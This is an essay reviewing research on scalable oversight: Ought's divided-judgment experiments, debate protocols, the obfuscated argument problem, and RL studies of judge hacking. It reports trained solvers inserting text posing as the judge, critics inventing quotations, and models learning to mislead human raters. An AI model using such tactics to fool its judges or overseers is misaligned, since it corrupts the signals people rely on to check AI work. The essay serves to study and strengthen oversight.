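Ought did not show that judges reliably chose the honest expert. It reported no win rates and did not compare these judges with people who could read the whole review. One question grew into 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the game much more like a debate.

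Malicious experts sometimes won because a judge had misread something, so Ought began looking into giving each piece to several people and taking a vote. Finding good strategies was harder. Ought had hoped that players trying to win would discover good ways to divide questions, but many of their methods suited only this game's rules and reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested asking the experts how to choose between the answers, then following that procedure. None of the strategies was good enough alone. This supports Saunders's earlier point that somebody has to work out how to divide a task before people who see only small pieces can do it well.

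### Forty-nine arguments about films

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) replaced the open-ended questioning with fixed arguments. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, which they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. They then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. Another expert added quotations as counterevidence.

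Different judges then rated single steps without seeing the others. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, while others assumed that the smaller claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. An argument passed only if every step passed. The pass marks below are the ones that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
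|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| An argument split into steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Only one of the 25 false claims was accepted under these pass marks, but Ought chose them after seeing the ratings. If a step instead passed when about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely right than wrong, nine of the 25 would be accepted.

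Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Most of the improvement over that baseline came from showing judges some quotations, and the further gain from splitting the argument could be due to chance. Some judges in the split version could also read more text. Nobody judged the argument after reading all of it, so the experiment can't show whether people judge an argument better in pieces than as a whole.

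Requiring every step to pass makes it harder for a liar to get an argument accepted, but also for an honest expert. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound four-step argument passes 41% of the time, which is close to what happened here. A sound 40-step argument would pass about once in 7,500 times.

One of the false claims that got through was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. The error was in the step from the smaller claims to the conclusion, and the judges assigned to check that step missed it. The opposing expert couldn't explain the error because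 the rules allowed only quotations.

Another claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to confirm it. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. Here, splitting the judgment made the mistake possible, much as Dai had feared.

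These attacks were not strong, because Ought's staff wrote only one argument for each claim and nobody searched through thousands of versions for the one most likely to fool the judges. An attacker who could do that search would presumably get more than nine false claims past the judges.

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. According to Ought's *Updates*, building products and testing ideas is one of the best ways to affect AI safety. Ought also released software for dividing tasks among language models, which could by then do work that had once needed dozens of people. In 2019, its system based on GPT-2, an early language model, answered only about 30% of a set of questions that needed splitting.

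### One bad step that nobody can find

A group can also reach the wrong answer even when every judge reads every piece correctly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described how this happened in 2020, when they ran debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated argument problem*.

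Suppose an intruder has hidden a program on one of the company's 1,024 servers. Both debaters know it is there, perhaps because stolen files have appeared for sale, but neither knows which server holds it. The dishonest debater claims that the network is clean because the first 512 servers are clean and so are the last 512. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but has to guess which. After ten such splits, the debate reaches a single server, which has a one in 1,024 chance of being the one with the program. The judge will almost certainly inspect a clean server, correctly find nothing, and rule for the dishonest debater.

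The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest debater might offer the same 1,024 statements if the network were clean. A dishonest opponent could then insist that one of them was false without saying which. Whether the network is clean or has one infected server, almost every server the judge checks will be clean. To have a 95% chance of finding a single infected server, the judge would have to inspect 973 of the 1,024, so the debate would save little work.

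In this example the honest debater could win by talking about the stolen files instead. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments were harder to counter. To build one, a debater starts with an answer that may be false and chooses a supporting statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. Repeating this many times divides the doubt among so many steps that none looks suspicious, and the debater doesn't need to know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, though they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

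They also encountered a simpler trick, in which every statement is true but the statements together suggest something false. They responded by letting the honest debater dispute whether the statements support the answer. Ought's judges had been asked a similar question about the Chinese ban and still missed the gap, but in that case the opponent could not explain it to them.

Amplification has the same weakness as debate. A copy may divide a question into subquestions that her assistants can't answer reliably, and someone at the top may not be able to tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without examining all of it. Meta-execution would not help, because it protects copies from harmful material, and nothing they read here is harmful.

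### Making the accuser put a number on it

In the prover-estimator protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed which debater has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one of these claims and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

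When Alice says both halves of the infected network are clean, Bob can give each half a 50% chance of being clean. She doesn't know which half holds the intruder's program, so she can't reliably say which figure is wrong or in which direction. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. Their proof builds his strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

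Bob's tactic also works against some true claims. Suppose all 1,024 servers are clean and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being clean. If the risks are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is only 36%. Alice knows that his figures are too low, but each is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by challenging one. The protocol rejects her claim, as it rejected the false one.

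To win, Alice needs a stable argument, one that survives small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims. For example, a programmer could provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program survives some doubt about each one. One stable argument is enough, even if all the others for the same claim are unstable. An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

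Without a stable argument, Alice may fail to get a true claim accepted, but false claims still don't get through. How much this matters depends on how many important truths have stable arguments. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed a similar condition, concluding that people could trust a large argument if it would take many errors to overturn it. But they believed that many important decisions have no such argument. One researcher who admired the new proof doubted that it should change anyone's mind much about the danger of obfuscated arguments.

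The proof also assumes that humans answer the final questions correctly. It therefore addresses errors hidden in the structure of an argument, but doesn't make the analyst any harder to mislead.

### Ten clean records and one altered server

Combining the pieces can go wrong even when nobody hides an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly working against its developers. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Someone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, even if the researchers were honest about the uncertainty in each paper.

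The same thing can happen to the analyst's group. Suppose the copies think there is a 20% chance that someone stole files on Monday night, and each copy examines the record of a different machine. Every record would look clean if there had been no theft, and each would still look clean half the time if there had been one. But all the machines keep their records on one central server, and there is a 10% chance that a thief would have altered the records there to make them all look clean.

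Each copy allows for this. She correctly works out that, after a theft, her record would look clean with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55%. If all n records look clean, a copy who treats them as independent will calculate the chance of this after a theft as 0.55ⁿ. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1, because a single alteration would affect every record. The two calculations soon give very different results:

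| Clean records | Chance of a theft, if the copy assumes independence | Actual chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00016% | 2.4% |

With ten records, the true risk is about 39 times what the group believes. Collecting more records makes the group more confident but hardly reduces the risk, which can't fall below 2.4%. An intruder who knows how the group works will attack the central server, because he can then mislead the whole group without having to write anything persuasive.

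Small messages can make this mistake easier. The copy who combines the answers may see only that [a], [b] and [c] all point to the same conclusion, not that they came from one server. She could ask about the source of each, but some connections are hard to find by comparing pieces. Suppose two records each independently have a 50% chance of being wrong, and a third is wrong only when exactly one of the first two is. Copies who compared the records in pairs would find no connection, because any two are independent, even though any two together determine whether the third is wrong.

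Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of supervising AI by dividing tasks don't handle correlated evidence well enough to judge whether an AI system is safe. A group could base its decision on a few key pieces of evidence, but then it has to trust whoever picks them. Engineers already map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which helps with the connections someone has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting useful wherever people judge the pieces better than the whole, but they regard how often that is true of difficult research as an open question.

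### Measuring an attack before and after one division

In experiments so far, people who each saw only part of an argument could reject some false arguments, but nobody has shown that fooling them takes more effort than fooling someone who reads everything. The failures also suggest that splitting a task may lead attackers to target the way it is divided and put back together instead of the reader.

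Researchers could test whether splitting helps by giving an AI attacker a set of false claims and having it search for arguments that get them accepted under each of three arrangements. The argument would go to a single expert who reads all of it, to twenty experts who each read all of it and vote, or to twenty experts who each see only small pieces. The two groups of twenty should get the same total working time, because otherwise a benefit from extra labour could look like a benefit from splitting.

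The experiment should measure how many candidate arguments the attacker has to try before one reliably works on people who haven't seen it before. If the attacker needs twice as many tries against the divided group as against the single expert, and also more than against the jury, one round of splitting has added some security. If the number of tries varies as it would in a random search, about 33 separate searches for each arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The attacker must know exactly how the group divides its work and be able to practise on groups of volunteers. Otherwise the group may look secure only because the attacker knows less about it than about a single reader.

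The researchers should fix the pass marks in advance so that all three arrangements accept the same share of true claims, say 90%. Otherwise, an arrangement could look secure just by rejecting almost everything. Ought's divided judges rejected 14 of 24 true claims even at their best setting. People who don't write the arguments should choose the claims, and no judge should see two pieces of the same argument.

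For every successful attack, the researchers should record whether a judge misread a piece, whether everyone read the pieces correctly but the conclusion didn't follow from them, or whether several pieces depended on one corrupted source. If splitting cuts misreadings by 90% but the attacker gets through just as quickly by corrupting the source, the group is no safer, even though the individual copies are.

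Christiano's plan depends on every round multiplying the difficulty of an attack, so a good result should lead to another test in which groups replace the individual experts. If both rounds doubled the attacker's work, that would be the first experimental evidence for the growth he hoped for. If the second round added nothing, the developers would still have a judge that is harder to manipulate, but forty more rounds might not improve it.

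## What happens when AI systems are trained against a fallible judge

Ought's malicious experts wrote one false argument at a time. Reinforcement learning gives an AI system many thousands of attempts, so it tests a judge much harder. Training by imitation would avoid most of this trial and error, but developers may not always be able to rely on it. Several teams have used reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers, hiding the answers from the judge so they could check whether the responses it approved were correct.

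### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the results of such training on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human ratings. The team trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

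| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests. After training, its wrong programs often passed all the tests a student wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, much as Bowkis and colleagues expect of AI-written safety research.

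Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the story experiments (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that GPT-4o estimated 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the stories. Since neither model had the text needed to answer most questions, training could teach little except how to sound right.

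Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they restored the original faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the tests on people. In a reply printed with the critique, the original team said that shortened texts are common in practice, and that they hid the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

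The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They describe training in which nobody can check the answer. This is closer to the situation that worries Christiano, except that a more capable AI system would presumably know the answer itself. The programming result is stronger evidence, because cut-off text affected only about a third of those problems and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

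### A solver alone with its judge

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback) avoids those faults by using competition mathematics, where the judge can read everything that matters. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve the problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

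The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. With no opponent, the solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses, declined steadily.

The solver had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Using eight votes from the same model gave no protection against this.

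This kind of trick works on almost any problem, so the solver doesn't have to find a new attack for each one. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at getting the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They warn that even a few training tasks with exploitable rewards could therefore have a large effect.

The team also asked the solver to write short numbered steps, hoping that the judge would find them easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, which shows that dividing an argument into small steps can fail to help when the same reader sees them all. The researchers suspect that the format distracted the solver from the mathematics. The experiment didn't test meta-execution, because the judge still read the whole solution.

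### Adding an opponent

The 2018 debate proposal predicted that an opponent would expose such tricks. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported a benefit from training debaters, but they told each debater which answer to defend, so they couldn't show whether training leads a model to choose the right answer.

In the DeepMind experiment, the solver chose its own answer. The same model also learned to play a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling:

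| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The researchers describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers, and the figure is the share of it that the critic closed:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

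The percentage is sensitive to small errors because the whole gap is less than five points. The ceiling estimate also comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of the estimate's 95% interval, the same improvement would close about 66% of the gap.

The plateau matters more than the peak because the researchers needed the true answers to find the peak, and developers won't have those answers on the tasks where they most need a judge. Developers who trained without a critic could easily continue past the peak, and the rising reward would make the training look successful.

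Some of the protection may have come from slower learning. For stability, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of slower learning from that of the critic.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The solver exploited this judge sooner than the stronger one. Adding a critic helped, but the critic often bluffed by inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply to the critic, its accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge and a critic. Allowing a reply hadn't helped with the stronger judge, so a longer debate may be most useful to a judge that can't solve the problem alone.

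### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic also earns its reward from the judge, so it has the same incentive to exploit the judge's errors. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to the DeepMind team's post accompanying the paper. The team thinks debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players.

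Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit, prevented the collapse in all three cases. But such limits may leave a critic no room to explain a subtle mistake. Even within the limits, the critic learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

The team accepts a dishonest critic in principle, because developers would discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. The critic's role is to attack every solution as hard as possible. This arrangement works only while the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

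In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In debates with four turns, it also learned to say first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. Its final accuracy was between those reached by training on the judge alone and training on true answers.

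The two studies seem to disagree about whether an opponent protects the judge. Critique length probably explains much of the difference. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens a turn, or roughly 550 words, several times DeepMind's highest limit. DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge when it had no length limit. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also had the last word in the main experiment.

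When the critic dominated, accuracy rose in one study and collapsed in the other, which is harder to explain. A solver can still learn from a judge that rejects nearly everything, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive more reward on average. Wells and colleagues also used easier problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of them, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this is why the team set a short limit on its reasoning. Part of the improvement could have come from learning to work within that limit. DeepMind's solver had more mathematics to learn, so it needed an accurate judge for longer.

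The result from Wells and colleagues is also preliminary. The main comparison used one random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic.

### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles, and studied the judges' verdicts without training any models. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points, on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions. This matters more for training than accepting more correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

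In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference because it was no better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked less for themselves. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, 67 to 82% of correct verdicts showed independent checking without a critic, but only 16 to 31% did with one. It summarised the critic's claims when it should have tested them. Elasky and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A comment on their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, adds that a critic from the same model family as the judge may miss the same errors.

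A critic can also recognize an error and still fail to convince the judge of it. DeepMind's researchers found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

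Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a method that takes less compute, generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and selecting the strongest critiques brought almost no further benefit.

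DeepMind's early experiments suggested the opposite, since critics that didn't learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. A solver that trains for many steps can learn a fixed critic's habits, but selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions doesn't let it learn from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across many questions. It also tested only a few dozen problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

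In a harder test of the prover-estimator protocol, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it and reported misaligned incentives in *When Debate Fails*, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

### Whether a better judge lasts longer

How quickly a solver finds a judge's errors may depend mainly on the difference in ability between the two, in which case any fixed judge becomes unsafe as solvers improve. It may instead depend more on the quality of the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations using 12 pairings of small models on school arithmetic problems.

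The table shows what happened when the smallest solver trained against three judges from the same family. The "fooled fraction" starts at zero and reaches 100% when the judge accepts every wrong answer:

| Size of judge, in parameters | Chance it initially rated a right answer above a wrong one | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 30% | Fooled fraction after 100 to 150 steps | Solver's accuracy, start and step 150 |
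|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 14 | 98% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 17 | 82% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 89% | 49 | 37% | 33%, 33% |

Better judges tended to be fooled less deeply across the 12 pairings, with a correlation of −0.69. Size alone was a poor predictor, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended with fooled fractions between 37% and 85%. Judges sometimes accepted very simple errors. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge approved, every step was right until the solver added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

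The results for pace are less clear. In one comparison Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its solver reached a fooled fraction of 50% about 3.5 times sooner, the reverse of what the first view predicts. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as their solvers, so the study provides little evidence about judges supervising more capable solvers.

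Going from the second judge to the third made the solver take almost three times as many steps. Christiano's plan needs an improvement of that size in every round. But Wang got it by switching to a larger model with abilities the smaller one lacked, whereas security amplification has to get it from copies of the existing judge.

Adding different judges may not be enough. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts while preventing it from reasoning before it answered. The share of its own answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%.

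Shared errors account for only a small part of that figure. After training, each of the three judges accepted between 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so even if their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47%. Training had made the answers more convincing to every judge, including the two that were not used in it.

Zhou found that a much better defence was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to judge. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. The analyst could do something similar by writing down what she thinks caused the traffic before reading the AI system's explanation. But the method works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge usually could, because it was allowed to reason and the solver wasn't. An analyst who doesn't know the cause would reject true explanations as well as false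 ones.

### Giving the judge some true answers

Giving the judge even a few reliable answers may help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy again collapsed during long training against an AI evaluator while the reward rose, apparently because the solver exploited the evaluator's tendency to say yes. When the evaluator had the true answer for just 1% of the prompts, the collapse did not occur.

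For tasks without known answers, a careful jury might supply that 1%. A million training debates would then require 10,000 jury verdicts. If each verdict took 24 hours of work, as in the earlier example of twelve jurors, the total would be about 120 working years instead of 12,000. The solver would still be trained as if the jury's mistakes were correct.

Another option is to retrain the judge as the solver improves. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) did this by training a model to write abstracts for medical research grants and a judge to tell them from real ones. The researchers kept old outputs in the judge's training data so that it wouldn't forget the tricks it had already seen. The judge's new information came from abstracts written by people, and no such examples exist for work that no person can do.

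That experiment also shows that people and AI judges can respond very differently to the same text. Before training, the model's abstracts fooled five AI judges at most 4% of the time, but they fooled biomedical experts 44% of the time, rising to 55% after training. A person might easily reject a solution in which the solver pretends to be the judge, yet miss something an AI judge would notice. Apart from the study by Wen and colleagues, all the evidence that models learn to exploit a judge's errors during training, and that an opponent slows this down, comes from AI judges. It also comes from tasks with checkable answers, and DeepMind's researchers expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect on tasks without them.

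### Training against a judge that grows stronger

None of these experiments tests security amplification. In most of them the judge never changed, and where it did, it learned from outside examples. Nobody divided a judgment among copies of a weak judge, trained a new judge to reproduce the group's verdicts, and then checked whether a solver took longer to exploit the new judge.

Researchers could do this with existing models, starting with a small judge, J₀, and a group of its copies that each see only a piece of a solution. They would train a second judge, J₁, to reproduce the group's verdicts, then build J₂ from copies of J₁ and J₃ from copies of J₂ in the same way. They would then train a new solver against each judge until the fooled fraction reached 30%.

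At least three rounds are necessary to tell whether the difficulty doubles or grows by a fixed amount each round. If J₀ lasts 50 steps and J₁ lasts 100, either is possible. With doubling, J₂ would last 200 steps and J₃ 400, while with 50 steps added each round, they would last 150 and 200. If runs vary as much as they did with Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge, about ten solvers for each judge would give an 80% chance of telling 150 steps from 200.

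As in the proposed test with human experts, the team should build a second series of judges from groups whose members all read the whole solution and vote. The team should give this series the same amount of computation as the first and set every judge in both to accept the same share of correct solutions. No judge should learn from true answers at any stage, or the researchers would be measuring what it had learned from those answers.

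Each solver should train once alone and once with a critic, since the two defences might work better together or make each other unnecessary. Wells and colleagues paid about $2.50 per training step. If the difficulty doubled every round, training one solver for each of the four judges would take 750 steps in total. Ten repeats each with and without a critic would then cost at most about $40,000, not counting building the judges or running the second series.

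When a solver fools J₃, the researchers should show the same solutions to the group of J₂ copies that J₃ learned to imitate. If the group rejects them, the weakness came from distillation, and better training might remove it. If the group accepts them too, the attack works even when the judging is divided into pieces. The researchers should then also test those solutions on human experts, because a method that removes only the weaknesses peculiar to AI judges would not make human judgment safer to rely on.
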